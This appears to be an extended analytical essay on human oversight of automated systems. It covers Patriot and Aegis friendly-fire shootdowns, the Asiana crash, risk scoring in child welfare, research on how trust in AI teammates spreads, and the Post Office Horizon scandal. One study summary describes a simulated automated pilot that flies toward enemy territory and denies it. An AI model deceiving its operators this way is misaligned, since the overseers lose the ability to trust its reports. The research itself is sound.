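Kahn and colleagues report that in some of the 2003 incidents Patriot was in semi-automatic mode and an operator confirmed the engagement of a wrongly identified track. The Tornado engagement appears to be one of these. The crew made a commission error, but it is hard to say that they had better evidence. Their communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, and they could reach their headquarters only through a radio relay with a neighbouring battery. They also lacked the codes for a second type of IFF signal that all coalition aircraft used.

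The British board of inquiry thought that waiting would probably have saved the Tornado, because the system would have reclassified it as its flight path changed. It put the time available at about one minute. Hawley gives less than ten seconds for the same engagement, and Cummings (2006), in *Automation and Accountability in Decision Support System Interface Design*, writes that Patriot operators had ten seconds to veto the computer's solution. A crew could call the next battery in a minute but could do little more than press the button or not in ten seconds. The British figure is probably more accurate for the Tornado, since the board had the aircraft's data recorder and witness statements from both countries.

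American investigators found that the Patriot crew had followed the procedures and rules of engagement. Nobody was charged or disciplined, according to American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004). The British board agreed that the crew had followed the rules, but it counted the rules themselves among the causes, along with Patriot's firing doctrine and training. It also blamed the software's criteria for identifying anti-radiation missiles, which covered many types from around the world instead of only those Iraq might have. A working transponder would have prevented the shot even under the same policy.

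The second aircraft lost was a US Navy F/A-18. After the Tornado, commanders wanted a "second look" before any launch, as Hawley recounts. They left Patriot in automatic mode but had units keep their launchers on standby, so that the system could not fire until somebody made a launcher ready. Then radar interference produced a false ballistic missile on the screens. The officer directing the battalion's fire ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready," meaning only to prepare. But the batteries below him were still in automatic mode, so the first available launcher fired. The missile, searching for a target that did not exist, hit the F/A-18.

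The commanders had tried to require human permission without changing the machine's default. The officer therefore understood "ready" as a step before the decision to fire, when in automatic mode it was the decision. He either did not know which mode the batteries were in or forgot under pressure. An Army board later recommended a reprimand for failing to stop the missile in flight, which Hawley thought unfair.

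After this second loss, the Air Force, which controlled Patriot's operations, took away the units' authority to fire, even in self-defence. Crews then needed specific permission to act on the machine's output. Hawley points out that this was hardly practical against ballistic missiles, which often arrive before anyone can give permission, and that it more or less took Patriot out of the war. No more ballistic missiles came after the change. The Air Force still held the authority to fire when he wrote in 2017.

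### Two people in a van

The default mode would have mattered less if the crews had been able to question it. Hawley, who investigated the shootdowns for the Army, found that its personnel practices tended to put inexperienced soldiers in the key positions of the chain of command. Two people inside a van were responsible for the engagements. After the 1991 war, the Army had also reduced its crews' experience and training.

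The training consisted largely of what the Army's own investigators called "rote drills". Crews practised air battles much as they practised setting up the equipment, by repeating a routine until they could do it quickly. The tests that certified them measured the same routines, so crews and commanders had good reason to think they were ready for combat. Patriot had misclassified tracks in a series of operational tests, but the operators' training never covered this. Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003) quotes an Army briefing as saying that twelve years of concentrating on ballistic missiles had let other skills decline, including those operators need to keep track of everything in the air.

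The war in Iraq involved few enemy missiles and many friendly aircraft, whereas fast drills and an automatic default would have suited a heavy missile attack. The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the US Secretary of Defense, counted nine engagements of enemy ballistic missiles in 30 days. Coalition aircraft flew some 41,000 sorties in that time, more than 4,000 for each engagement. The board called the operating protocol "largely automatic", said that operators had learned to trust the software, and recommended giving them more oversight and control.

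But the same board judged Patriot a substantial success against missiles, the targets the policy was meant for. Patriot fired on all nine missiles that threatened defended areas, and none did any damage.

Hawley concludes that an automated system with an inadequately trained crew is in practice fully automatic, whatever mode it is in. The Tornado shootdown supports this conclusion, because the mode required a human decision but the crew had already learned in drills which decision to make. The Army later tested a larger command post for Patriot battalions, modelled on the combat information centre of the Navy's Aegis cruisers.

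### Aegis and the Vincennes

Aegis can also fire without human input, but the Navy's training and doctrine favour human decisions. Several qualified sailors, both officers and enlisted, help identify a track, and they can do so by hand even when the system is in an automatic setting. Kahn and colleagues also cite a 1991 Navy training manual that warned crews that parts of the system might not work properly and placed responsibility squarely on the people on watch.

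This did not prevent the best-known Aegis disaster, in July 1988, when the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf and killed all 290 people on board. Aegis data correctly indicated a civilian aircraft that was climbing, but crew members reported a military aircraft descending towards them. The ship was fighting Iranian boats at the time, intelligence had warned of an attack that weekend, and an Iraqi jet had hit another American ship, the USS Stark, the year before.

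Accurate data can still be hard to interpret. Cummings describes a display that did not show how fast a target's altitude was changing. To tell whether the airliner was climbing or descending, sailors had to compare readings taken at different times and subtract in their heads, on a scratch pad or on a calculator, during a battle. A crew that already expects an attack may not notice a mistake in that subtraction.

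Kahn and colleagues treat the Vincennes as a case of bias against automation, the reverse of Patriot. This goes a little beyond the evidence. The crew would have shown such a bias if they had seen that the aircraft was climbing and refused to believe it, but they seem to have misread or overlooked the information. Kahn and colleagues themselves cite later Navy research that pointed to the interface and to people's tendency to notice what confirms their expectations. Still, the case shows that a policy of giving people the last word helps only when they understand the situation better than the machine does, which they may not when they are exhausted or frightened.

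### Doubting the machine and doubting the contact

The 1991 manual also covered what to do when a contact does not answer the IFF signal. It warned that the equipment might be faulty and advised getting as many aircraft as possible to take a look. But if time was short and no correct reply came, "we must assume that the contact is an enemy." The manual came out three years after the Vincennes shootdown, so it cannot explain that event. However, *Naval Ordnance and Gunnery*, an older Navy textbook, already had the ship assume that an aircraft that fails to reply is an enemy and take defensive action.

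A crew with a norm of doubting its equipment can therefore still be quick to shoot. The norm concerns whose judgement to use, which is a separate question from what to do by default when nobody's judgement is good enough. The nuclear operators in the previous section could be both sceptical and cautious by distrusting the aid and holding the reactor's power steady. A ship that may be under missile attack has no such safe option, because holding fire puts its crew at risk and firing could kill an airliner's passengers.

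The two attitudes can conflict. Suppose that enemies never answer the IFF signal. If 1% of the 41,000 friendly sorties in 2003 had a dead transponder, there would be 410 silent friendly flights and nine silent missiles, so about 2% of silent contacts would be hostile. If 5% had a dead transponder, there would be 2,050 silent friendly flights, and the hostile share would fall to about 0.4%. The more a crew doubts the IFF equipment, the less it should conclude from silence, yet the manual's rule began with doubt about the equipment and ended by treating a missing reply as a sign of an enemy.

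These percentages are too low for a real engagement, because speed, height and course also help to identify a contact, and most flights look nothing like a missile. It can also be right to fire on a small probability. If letting a missile through is 50 times as bad as shooting down a friendly aircraft, firing is the better choice whenever the chance of an enemy exceeds 1 in 51, or just under 2%. In the example, a crew should fire on a silent contact if 1% of transponders fail, but not if 5% do. A rule like the Navy's might be reasonable for a ship with hundreds of people on board, but somebody has to know how often friendly transponders fail to judge whether it is a good one.

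### The Gettysburg in 2024

Another Aegis cruiser shot down a friendly jet in December 2024. The USS Gettysburg was in the Red Sea with the aircraft carrier Harry S. Truman, under attack by drones and missiles from Yemen's Houthi forces, when it fired at two F/A-18s returning to the carrier. The crew of the first jet ejected and survived, and the missile fired at the second narrowly missed. The Navy released its investigation a year later.

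The jets appeared on the cruiser's screens as "unknown". The team in the combat information centre "believed them to be enemy anti-ship cruise missiles", according to the investigation quoted in The Aviationist's *U.S. Navy Releases Findings of Investigation on USS Truman’s Eventful Deployment* (2025). The ship's IFF system and the datalink that shares the positions of friendly aircraft had both failed repeatedly during the deployment. But TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* reports that the sailors on watch did not know the IFF was faulty. According to The Washington Times (2025), the shift had changed while the jets were returning, but the new watch should still have been able to tell from "multiple data points" that they were friendly.

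More than three decades after the Navy had warned crews in writing that IFF might fail, this crew assumed that it was working. Investigators attributed this to "expectation and false belief" in their report, quoted in Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025). The crew trusted the machine more than one would expect under the Navy's policy, and they were no more careful about the contact. Somebody had known about the IFF failures, but the information did not reach the people who needed it. A policy of doubting the machine is useful only if crews can find out about its faults.

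Unlike the understaffed Patriot van, the Gettysburg had a whole team in its combat information centre. The investigators nevertheless concluded that the captain had lost awareness of the situation and that his team could not help him regain it. The Navy's summary, U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025), lists a "lack of forceful backup" and too little joint training among the contributing causes. The cruiser had spent only seven of the previous 45 days with the carrier's group.

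The authority to stop firing also went unused. After the first report of the engagement, the battle watch captain gave no order to hold or cease fire for almost five minutes, although a voice on the radio had already said, "Stop shooting at us." The investigators called the commanding officer's decision to fire "neither reasonable nor prudent", according to the Washington Examiner's *Avoidable mishaps during USS Harry S Truman deployment could have been ‘catastrophic’*. But they also thought people at several levels could have prevented it. The Navy has since spent more than $55 million correcting faults in Aegis, including an IFF problem that was not limited to cruisers.

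The public version of the investigation is heavily redacted, so it is hard to tell whether anyone on the Gettysburg was consciously applying a rule about unknown contacts. The ship had been under attack that night from weapons that look much like a returning jet on radar, and this may have been reason enough to fire.

### How far the comparison goes

The Army's Patriot and the Navy's Aegis had different jobs as well as different rules, so comparing them does not isolate the effect of the rules. In 2003, Patriot was there to stop ballistic missiles and had no assigned role against aircraft except to defend itself against anti-radiation missiles. Its operators had very little time to decide, which was a good reason for an automatic default. An Aegis cruiser protects itself and other ships from many kinds of attack, and it has room for a large team. These missions may partly explain why the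 Army preferred the machine and the Navy preferred people. If so, they could also explain some of the difference in the two systems' accidents.

There are also too few accidents to compare. US Patriot units fired in 11 engagements in 2003 and hit friendly aircraft in two of them, a rate of 18% that alarmed the Army. Nobody has published that rate alongside an equivalent one for Aegis, and the three Aegis and Patriot episodes took place in different wars with different versions of the equipment. A count of shootdowns also leaves out the times when a rule worked, such as when an operator in semi-automatic mode looked twice and did not fire. Much of what is known about Patriot's culture comes from Hawley, who had predicted trouble and was not a neutral observer. However, the Defense Science Board and the British inquiry independently described crews who had learned to trust the system.

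The cases are better evidence of how policies work than of which policy is safer. The F/A-18 was lost because a specific mode and a specific order interacted, and that sequence would be dangerous in any service.

### An airline and a child-welfare office

Airlines also write down how much they want their pilots to use automation. Flight Safety Foundation's *Flight Safety Digest* (1999) published a NASA study of Continental Airlines pilots moving to the highly automated Boeing 757, along with the company's written "automation philosophy". The pilots generally liked the automation, but some worried about losing their basic flying skills.

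The worry came up again after Asiana Flight 214, a South Korean Boeing 777, hit a seawall just short of the runway at San Francisco on 6 July 2013, killing three passengers. The weather was clear, but the radio signal that guides aircraft down the correct slope was out of service, so the crew had to judge the descent by eye. The captain at the controls was new to the 777 and had an instructor beside him. While trying to descend faster, he unintentionally put the autothrottle, which adjusts engine power, into a state where it no longer maintained the aircraft's speed, though he believed it still would. The speed fell to about 103 knots, when it should have been 137, and the crew noticed too late to climb away.

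The US National Transportation Safety Board, which investigated the crash, found in its 2014 report that Asiana's policy emphasised full use of automation and did not encourage pilots to fly by hand on ordinary flights. The board thought more manual flying might have helped this pilot notice the falling speed and add power, and it recommended that the airline change the policy. But the board did not include the policy in its statement of probable cause, which concerned the crew's handling of the approach and poor monitoring of airspeed. The board also criticised how Boeing's documents and Asiana's training explained the autothrottle.

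Asiana's pilots were free to override the automation at any moment, but they had little practice flying without it because the company preferred that they use it. A default of using automation can therefore weaken operators' ability to override it, even when they are allowed to.

Allegheny County in Pennsylvania, which includes Pittsburgh, restricted workers' permission to overrule a machine. In 2016, its child-welfare office introduced a program that gave each report of suspected abuse or neglect a risk score from 1 to 20. Staff who took the calls used the score, along with other information, to decide whether to send an investigator. For the highest scores, the default was to investigate, and a worker who disagreed needed a supervisor's approval to close the case. This policy favoured both the machine and caution about the child, although a family investigated unnecessarily might not see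 it as cautious. On Navy ships, trusting the machine and being cautious could lead to different decisions, but here both led to an investigation.

A software fault then created something close to an experiment. For a time, the program miscalculated some of the inputs to the scores, so staff unknowingly saw scores that were too high or too low. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020), Maria De-Arteaga, Riccardo Fogliato and Alexandra Chouldechova worked out the correct scores and compared them with what staff did. Workers were less likely to follow a recommendation when the score behind it was wrong, even where overriding it required a supervisor's approval.

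The result is encouraging, and the conditions help to explain it. The workers had evidence independent of the score, because they had heard the caller's account and could look up the family's history in the county's records. They also had much longer than a minute to decide. The Patriot crew in Kuwait had neither advantage. Because of the approval rule, some workers may still have accepted a score they doubted rather than bother a supervisor, and the data would not distinguish them from workers who agreed with it.

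## How teammates affect each other's trust, and whether doubts are voiced

People learn much of what they believe about an automated teammate from each other, since nobody on a team sees every case the machine handles. When the cruiser USS Gettysburg fired at two friendly jets, someone aboard knew that its identification friend or foe (IFF) system kept failing, but the sailors on watch did not. A colleague could have lowered their trust in the system by telling them.

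Teammates also influence each other without discussing the machine. Suppose a pilot joins a fleet that uses the engine-monitoring aid. A colleague tells her that it gave two false warnings last week, which is *information* about the aid. She then flies with captains who carry out its instructions without reading the gauges. This is a *descriptive norm*, meaning what members of a group usually do. The chief pilot praises crews who respond quickly and grumbles about those who stop to check. This expresses an *injunctive norm*, meaning what members approve or disapprove of.

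These influences can conflict, as when the colleague who complains about the false warnings obeys the aid anyway. They also call for different remedies. If the new pilot trusts a poor aid because nobody has told her about its failures, the airline can show her the records, but these will make little difference if she knows about the failures and follows the aid because the chief pilot expects it. It is harder to tell why she might copy the captains' habit. She may do so because she assumes they know something about the aid, which psychologists call *informational conformity*, or because she doesn't want to stand out, which they call *normative conformity*.

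### How a colleague's opinion changes trust

Guo, Yang and Shi (2023), in *TIP*, set out a mathematical model of how information about a robot spreads through a team. The name stands for "trust inference and propagation". In the model, each person has two running totals for each machine, α for good experience and β for bad. The totals define a beta distribution, a curve over the numbers from 0 to 1 that is highest around the levels of trust that best fit the person's experience. The person's trust is the mean of this distribution:

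trust = α / (α + β).

A pilot with α = 6 and β = 4 therefore has a trust of 0.6. Working with the machine changes her totals. If *p* measures how far the machine succeeded in the latest interaction and *q* measures how far it failed, then

new α = α + s × p

new β = β + f × q.

Each person gives successes a weight *s* and failures a weight *f*. Suppose this pilot has s = 1 and f = 2, so a failure counts twice as much as a success. A correct instruction raises her trust from 0.6 to 7/11, or about 0.64, while a wrong one lowers it to 6/12, or 0.5. A veteran with α = 60 and β = 40 also starts at 0.6, but with the same weights a wrong instruction lowers his trust only to about 0.59.

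These rules describe how people's trust changes, and that trust need not match the aid's reliability. If the aid is right 80% of the time, the pilot's trust will approach 0.8/(0.8 + 0.4), or about 0.67, no matter how long she flies with it.

A colleague's opinion changes the same totals. Let *t* be the pilot's own trust in the aid, *r* the colleague's trust in it, and *w* her trust in the colleague. If the colleague trusts the aid more than she does, then

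new α = α + s′ × w × (r − t).

If the colleague trusts it less, then

new β = β + f′ × w × (t − r).

Here s′ and f′ are her weights for good and bad reports. If f′ is 5, her trust in a captain is 0.8, and the captain's trust in the aid is 0.2, then β grows by 5 × 0.8 × 0.4 = 1.6, and her trust in the aid falls from 0.6 to 6/11.6, or about 0.52. With these weights, the captain's opinion lowers her trust nearly as much as a wrong instruction she sees for herself. If her trust in the captain were 0.4, her trust in the aid would fall to about 0.56.

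The equations have some odd consequences. A captain who agrees with her exactly has no effect on her trust, although hearing that an experienced colleague has reached the same conclusion should make her surer of it. If the captain repeats the same low opinion twice more, her trust falls to about 0.43, even though the aid has done nothing in the meantime. The model doesn't distinguish a repeated complaint from a new failure, and people who hear gossip may not distinguish them much better.

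Guo, Yang and Shi tested the model on 15 pairs of people who searched for targets with two drones. The model matched participants' trust ratings better than one that used only direct experience. This is good evidence that people's trust in a drone responds to a partner's opinion of it, but weaker evidence for these particular equations. A model with more parameters usually fits better, and another way of combining the two opinions might have fitted just as well.

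### Friends, strangers and rumours

If trust in a colleague determines how much her opinion counts, friends should influence each other more than strangers do. *Trust Propagation in Multi-Operator Multi-Autonomy (MOMA) Teams* (2025) describes a test of this with 64 people, some paired with a friend and others with a stranger. Each pair spent 15 sessions looking for threats in a simulation with two drones, one more reliable than the other. The drones made suggestions, but the pair made the final decisions. Participants rated their trust in drones they had worked with and in drones they knew only indirectly.

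Trust in the drones spread both between friends and between strangers. Friends trusted each other much more than strangers did, but they did not influence each other's trust in the drones significantly more. The model of Guo, Yang and Shi predicts more influence between friends, but the difference is small. In the pilot example, a bad report would lower her trust in the aid to about 0.51 if it came from a friend she trusted at 0.9, and to about 0.53 if it came from a stranger she trusted at 0.7. An experiment with 32 pairs could easily miss a gap of that size, so the result may not contradict the model. Another possible explanation is that people trust a friend to keep a secret or lend them money without thinking that the friend is a good judge of drones.

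Trust in the colleague does seem to matter when it is low. *You, Me, and the AI* (Erengin, Briker and de Jong, 2025) reports an online experiment and an observational study with a physical AI teammate. In both, a human teammate's trust in the AI strongly predicted the participant's own. This relationship disappeared when participants considered the human teammate less trustworthy. Perhaps people disregard a colleague they consider unreliable and listen about equally to everyone else, in which case an ordinary stranger would have as much influence as a friend. Testing this would require an experiment that varies how much people like a partner separately from how well the partner judges machines.

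Distrust of an AI teammate may also spread more easily than trust. For *Understanding the processes of trust and distrust contagion in Human–AI Teams*, Duan, Zhou and colleagues (2025) interviewed 36 people who had worked in three-member teams with an AI, and found that a trustworthy colleague could speed up the spread of either trust or distrust. Duan and colleagues then ran a laboratory experiment that linked pairs of teams, each with two people and an AI, on simulated reconnaissance flights. Distrust spread more easily than trust, both within teams and between them. Participants formed their views of their own team's AI by working with it, but word of mouth mattered more for their views of the other team's AI. The experiment had only 40 participants, or about ten pairs of teams, so it is uncertain how much more easily distrust spreads.

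The earlier example with costs of 9 and 1 doesn't support spreading distrust as a precaution. The team in that example should follow a system that is right 94% of the time and override one that is right 85% of the time. If the team overrides the better system because of a false rumour that it is only 85% reliable, it loses an extra 0.40 per decision. If the team follows the worse system because of false praise, it loses an extra 0.50. These losses are similar, so the team most needs accurate reports.

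### Following the group

People also respond to what their group does, even when nobody gives an opinion. Mutzner, Yasseri and Rauhut (2026), in *Bounded Normative Equivalence in Human–AI Cooperation*, studied whether this changes when one member is supposedly an AI. In each of ten rounds, three people and a computer program could each put up to 100 tokens into a shared pot. The experimenters multiplied the pot by 1.5 and divided it equally among the four. Each token in the pot therefore returned 0.375 to every player, so the giver lost 0.625 while the group as a whole gained 0.5.

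The program gave everything, gave nothing or matched the group's average from the round before. Some participants saw it labelled as a human and others as an AI. Mutzner and colleagues expected the AI label to reduce cooperation, since experiments with pairs often find that people cooperate less with machines. The label made no significant difference among the 236 participants in the final sample. An equivalence test, which the researchers had not planned in advance, ruled out an effect larger than 5 tokens. How much people gave depended mainly on what the group had given in the last round and on what they had given before.

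This looks like a descriptive norm, but people contributed similar amounts whether the program gave everything or nothing, even though this changed the total by 100 tokens. If people simply followed the total, the generous program should have raised their contributions. Some of the link between one round and the next may come from groups whose members were already generous. The experiment doesn't settle the matter, because it was less able to detect differences between the program's strategies than an effect of the label.

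The players also saw only the group's total and could not tell what the supposed AI had contributed. Mutzner and colleagues limit their conclusion to such settings. In the offices that Qadri and colleagues studied, everyone could see what the agent posted, and people had strong opinions about it. The players in the game also didn't have to rely on the program's judgement, so the result is more about willingness to cooperate than trust in a machine's output.

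People can also follow a group of machines. Tsuchiya and Baba (2026), in *More Isn't Always Better*, recruited 260 people in Japan for an experiment with one, three or five AI advisers. Each participant made one of three kinds of prediction in 50 cases: whether somebody earned more than $50,000, whether a defendant would reoffend, or whether a person on a speed date wanted to meet their partner again. They answered alone, read the advisers' predictions and reasons, and then answered again. Every adviser was right in exactly 70% of the cases, and the participants' first answers were right 64% of the time.

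Final answers were slightly more accurate with three advisers than with one. Average accuracy on the income task was 73.7% with three and 70.6% with one. Accuracy also improved on the dating task, but not significantly on the reoffending task. Five advisers were not significantly better than one on any task.

Agreement among the advisers mattered more than their number. The table shows the two ratios from the first section for people with three advisers. AI reliance is how often they switched to correct advice, and self-reliance is how often they kept a right answer when the advice was wrong. When the advisers disagreed, "advice" means the majority's answer.

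| | AI reliance, all agree | AI reliance, one dissents | Self-reliance, all agree | Self-reliance, one dissents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 0.90 | 0.46 | 0.21 | 0.60 |
| Reoffending | 0.54 | 0.31 | 0.42 | 0.75 |
| Dating | 0.59 | 0.37 | 0.32 | 0.65 |

People kept their own correct answers much more often when one adviser dissented. On the income task, they kept about a fifth of those answers when all three advisers were wrong, and three-fifths when one adviser disagreed with the wrong majority. Dissent also made people less willing to accept correct advice.

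Tsuchiya and Baba call the response to agreement over-reliance, which is only partly fair. Suppose three advisers are each right 70% of the time and make their mistakes independently. When they all agree, they are right about 93% of the time. When they split two to one, the majority is right 70% of the time, no better than a single adviser, so it makes sense to give more weight to a unanimous panel. When people first disagreed with the advice, their final answers were also slightly more accurate, on average, if the panel was unanimous.

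But these advisers were not independent, because they were all decision trees (simple programs that run a case through a series of tests) built from the same 500 training examples. Advisers with similar training tend to make the same mistakes, so their agreement is weaker evidence that they are right. Three identical advisers would always agree and still be right only 70% of the time. Agreement among three captains is also weaker evidence if they all trust the aid because they heard the same sales presentation.

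Few participants felt much pressure to agree with the panel. The average ratings of pressure were between 1.1 and 1.6 on a scale from 0 to 6, which suggests that most people followed the panel because they thought it was probably right. But one wrote that when the AIs formed a majority, "I felt I had to go along." Pressure from human colleagues may well be stronger, because they remember who disagreed with them.

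### Trust in better and worse teams

McNeese, Demir and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding the Role of Trust in Human-Autonomy Teaming*, kept their teams together for two seven-hour sessions, a week or two apart, whereas experiments with drones and advisers usually last about an hour. In each of 22 teams, one participant planned the route of a simulated remotely piloted aircraft and another photographed targets. Both believed that the pilot was a computer program, but it was a trained experimenter who typed messages with a restricted vocabulary.

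During the ten missions, the researchers sometimes made the displays fail or the "synthetic" pilot misunderstand a message. In the last ten minutes of the final mission, a simulated cyber-attack made the pilot fly towards enemy territory and deny doing so. Teams overcame about 65% of the display failures and 64% of the pilot's failures, but only 41% of the teams dealt with the attack.

The paper's detailed results only weakly support its summary's claim that low-performing teams trusted the pilot less than both medium- and high-performing teams. The difference appears in one of 25 questions, which asks whether people would tell the pilot about their own mistakes. Low-performing teams averaged 3.31 out of 5, medium ones 4.35 and high ones 3.79, and only the gap between low and medium was significant. Willingness to admit mistakes is also a strange measure of trust in a pilot. The paper is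 inconsistent about whether higher numbers mean stronger agreement or stronger disagreement, and its conclusions hold only if they mean stronger agreement.

Trust in the pilot fell from 4.09 after the first session to 3.54 after the second. McNeese and colleagues suggest that bad impressions built up over time. But participants filled in the second questionnaire shortly after the cyber-attack, when the pilot had just flown the wrong way and denied it, so it was sensible to trust it less. Trust within the team also fell, from 3.24 to 2.35. The pilot's failures may have damaged relations between the two people, but two seven-hour sessions could do that on their own.

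The humans in low-performing teams also trusted each other less. They more often wanted a way to monitor each other, and they were less willing to admit mistakes that could damage their reputation. McNeese and colleagues acknowledge that their data cannot show whether low trust made these teams perform badly or poor performance gave them more mistakes to hide.

### Why people keep doubts to themselves

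Those answers about admitting mistakes come close to measuring *psychological safety*, a team's shared belief that members can voice doubts or admit errors without being punished. Amy Edmondson, who studies organisations at Harvard Business School, made the idea prominent with a 1999 study of work teams in a manufacturing company. Psychological safety differs from trust in an automated teammate, which is about how well people expect the machine to perform rather than how they expect their colleagues to react.

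A crew can have well-calibrated trust in an automated aid without being open about doubts, or the reverse. Everyone might rightly doubt the aid but stay quiet because the captain chose it and dislikes complaints, so the crew still follows the aid as if they believed in it. In another crew, everyone might trust the aid too much but welcome objections. That crew can recover as soon as one person notices a problem.

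Suppose three crew members each have a 50% chance of noticing that an instruction is wrong. Assume they notice independently and don't look less carefully because others are looking too. If each person who notices speaks up 90% of the time, the crew has about an 83% chance of hearing at least one objection. If each speaks up only 20% of the time, the chance is about 27%. In that case, better gauges or more training in reading them would help much less than a captain who asks for objections, because even if everyone noticed the error, the crew would hear an objection only about 49% of the time.

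People who keep quiet about their doubts can also mislead one another. A first officer who doubts the aid but hears nobody object may conclude that the others trust it, while they conclude the same from her silence. The descriptive norm is then false, because everyone appears to trust the aid and nobody does. A single objection could reveal this. In Tsuchiya and Baba's experiment, one dissenting AI adviser helped participants keep their own answers, but this is only an analogy, because an AI, unlike a crew member, risks nothing by dissenting.

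None of the experiments above varied how safe people felt speaking up, so they are at best indirect evidence about psychological safety in teams with AI. Experimenters could test this directly by giving many teams the same aid, with the same planted errors, and having half of the team leaders invite doubts at the start. They would need to record separately who noticed each error, who mentioned it, and whether the team changed its decision. The final decision alone would not show whether everyone missed the error or someone noticed it and said nothing.

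The Gettysburg investigation suggests this distinction matters in practice. The Navy listed a "lack of forceful backup" among the causes, but a sailor who thought the contact was a missile had no reason to object. Only sailors who suspected it was a friendly aircraft could have withheld a doubt, and the published findings do not establish how many suspected this.

### Reporting culture and just culture

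A doubt voiced in the cockpit helps the crew on that flight, but it helps later crews only if it reaches people who can compare it with other doubts. In his 1997 book *Managing the Risks of Organizational Accidents*, the psychologist James Reason wrote that this requires a *reporting culture*, in which people are prepared to report their own errors and near misses. He thought this depended on practical matters, such as whether the form is easy to fill in, whether reports are confidential, and whether anyone replies. It also helps if the department that collects the reports is separate from the one that punishes people.

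Automation failures are hard to report because people often have to reveal their own mistakes in the process. A nurse who reports that a program missed a fracture may also be admitting that she relied on the program and missed the fracture herself. If she expects to be punished for her mistake, she will not tell the hospital about the program's error.

Reason's answer was a *just culture*, in which people feel safe to report safety information but also know where the line is between acceptable and unacceptable conduct. Reckless acts can still be punished, because Reason thought a blanket amnesty for them would lose the staff's respect. He recommended asking whether someone else with the same training would probably have done the same in that situation. If so, punishing the individual achieves little. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado would probably pass this test, because their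 drills had taught every crew to react the same way.

An organisation that improves its reporting culture should expect to record more errors. In a study of hospital units in the 1990s, Edmondson found that units with better leadership and working relationships recorded more medication errors, and she concluded that their staff were more willing to report them. Suppose staff on each of two wards notice 20 mistakes by an X-ray program, but one ward reports 16 and the other reports two. A manager who counts reports will wrongly conclude that the program makes eight times as many mistakes on the first ward.

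The NRC's *Safety Culture Common Language* for the nuclear industry lists, as one of its traits, an environment in which staff can raise concerns without fear of retaliation. However, even where staff can report a fault freely, the organisation may have already decided not to believe them.

### The Post Office and Horizon

The UK's Post Office introduced Horizon, a computer system supplied by Fujitsu, from 1999 to do its branches' accounts. Both the Post Office and the subpostmasters, who run local branches as independent businesses, depended on its figures. When Horizon showed a shortfall at a branch, the Post Office commonly held the subpostmaster responsible. More than 700 branch managers received criminal convictions between 1999 and 2015 (Rowe, *Police 'focussing on 15 suspects' in Post Office Horizon scandal probe*), and some went to prison.

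In many cases, no money was missing. The Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry (2025), a public inquiry led by the retired judge Sir Wyn Williams, found that bugs, errors and defects sometimes affected the original version of Horizon and could produce losses or gains that were "illusory rather than real". Williams was satisfied that a number of employees, some of them senior, knew this or should have known it. Yet for practical purposes the Post Office "maintained the fiction that its data was always accurate." Bugs also affected the version that replaced the original in 2010, and STV News' *Post Office Inquiry* reports the finding that employees of both Fujitsu and the Post Office knew about them.

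Subpostmasters did voice their doubts. Many have testified that they called the Post Office's helpline about shortfalls they could not explain, and that staff told them nobody else had the problem. Each saw only one branch, so they could not easily find out that this was false. For most of this period, courts in England and Wales also presumed that a computer was working properly unless somebody produced evidence that it was not, and subpostmasters had little access to the technical records that might have contained such evidence.

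Failing to combine reports can be disastrous even if everyone reasons carefully about their own case. Suppose an investigator thinks there is a 1% chance that the software creates false shortfalls. A credible subpostmaster then reports a loss that nobody can explain. If such a report is three times as likely when the software has this fault as when it does not, the odds of a fault rise from 1:99 to 3:99, or about 3%. Five investigators who each handle one such report will each be about 97% confident that the software does not have the fault. One investigator who sees all five reports, and can treat them as independent, gets odds of 243:99, or a 71% chance of a fault. These numbers are invented, and the real reports were much more varied, but the example illustrates why it was so damaging to tell people "you are the only one".

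The individual investigator in this example could be honest. The inquiry's finding is worse, because it means that some employees already had better evidence than any single complaint could provide, and the Post Office as an organisation still deferred to Horizon. Its employees may have privately thought little of the software, but the organisation relied on it completely when it demanded money or prosecuted people. The first officer in the first section also relied on an aid she did not trust, but she did so because she was busy and the procedure required it, while the Post Office had years to reconsider.

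"Knew or should have known" covers very different people. An engineer who knew about a bug may have kept quiet because he feared for his job, which would be a failure of psychological safety. A manager who never asked had no doubts to voice. Others may have known and decided that admitting it would be too expensive or embarrassing. Encouraging staff to speak up would help in the engineer's case but do little in the others.

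The public inquiry has not yet said how many there were of each. Its first volume focuses on the harm to victims and compensation, and The Independent's *First Post Office inquiry report stops short of attributing blame* explains that Williams left the question of fault for later. The inquiry's *Post Office Horizon Inquiry Volume 1 Rapid Read* (2025) lists themes that include what executives knew and when, and whether the Post Office's culture contributed to the scandal. The organisation's chair, Nigel Railton, has conceded in the Post Office's *We apologise unreservedly* that it "did not listen to postmasters". Rowe reports that the police investigation is also unfinished and is focusing on 15 suspects.

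Horizon is a poor guide to what happens among three people in a cockpit. Subpostmasters and the Post Office's investigators were not teammates in any ordinary sense. They had opposing interests whenever money seemed to be missing, and the Post Office had a reputation and a large computer system to defend. A captain who ignores a first officer's doubts about an engine will suffer the same consequences as the first officer, but the people who insisted that Horizon was accurate did not have to repay the shortfalls.

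## When accountability makes people check, and when it makes them defer

For years, subpostmasters had to answer for every shortfall Horizon displayed, while the people who vouched for the system did not have to answer for its errors. An organisation might try to prevent misplaced reliance on a system by making everyone who uses it explain their decisions. This can lead people to check the system's output more carefully, but it can also lead them to follow the system more closely if they think that will be easier to defend.

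### Accountability, responsibility, blame and liability

Accountability is the expectation of having to explain oneself, while *responsibility* is an obligation, such as a first officer's duty to monitor the engine gauges. Wilkins (2019), in *Can Accountability be Instilled, in the Absence of an Authority Figure*, makes the same distinction and adds that people can be accountable without an explicit duty. People can also be responsible without being accountable, as when a first officer has to monitor the gauges on a flight where nobody will ask whether she did.

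*Blame* is a judgement, usually made after some harm, that a person was at fault. *Legal liability* is a legal obligation to pay for the harm or accept a penalty. If a wrong instruction from the aid leads to an accident, passengers may blame the captain while a court orders the airline to pay. Blame and liability come after the event, but expecting them can affect what the captain does while he still has time to read the gauge.

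People may have to justify how they reached a decision (*process accountability*) or answer for its result (*outcome accountability*). After a crew shuts down an engine, for example, the chief pilot might ask whether they read the gauge first (process) or only whether they shut down the right engine (outcome).

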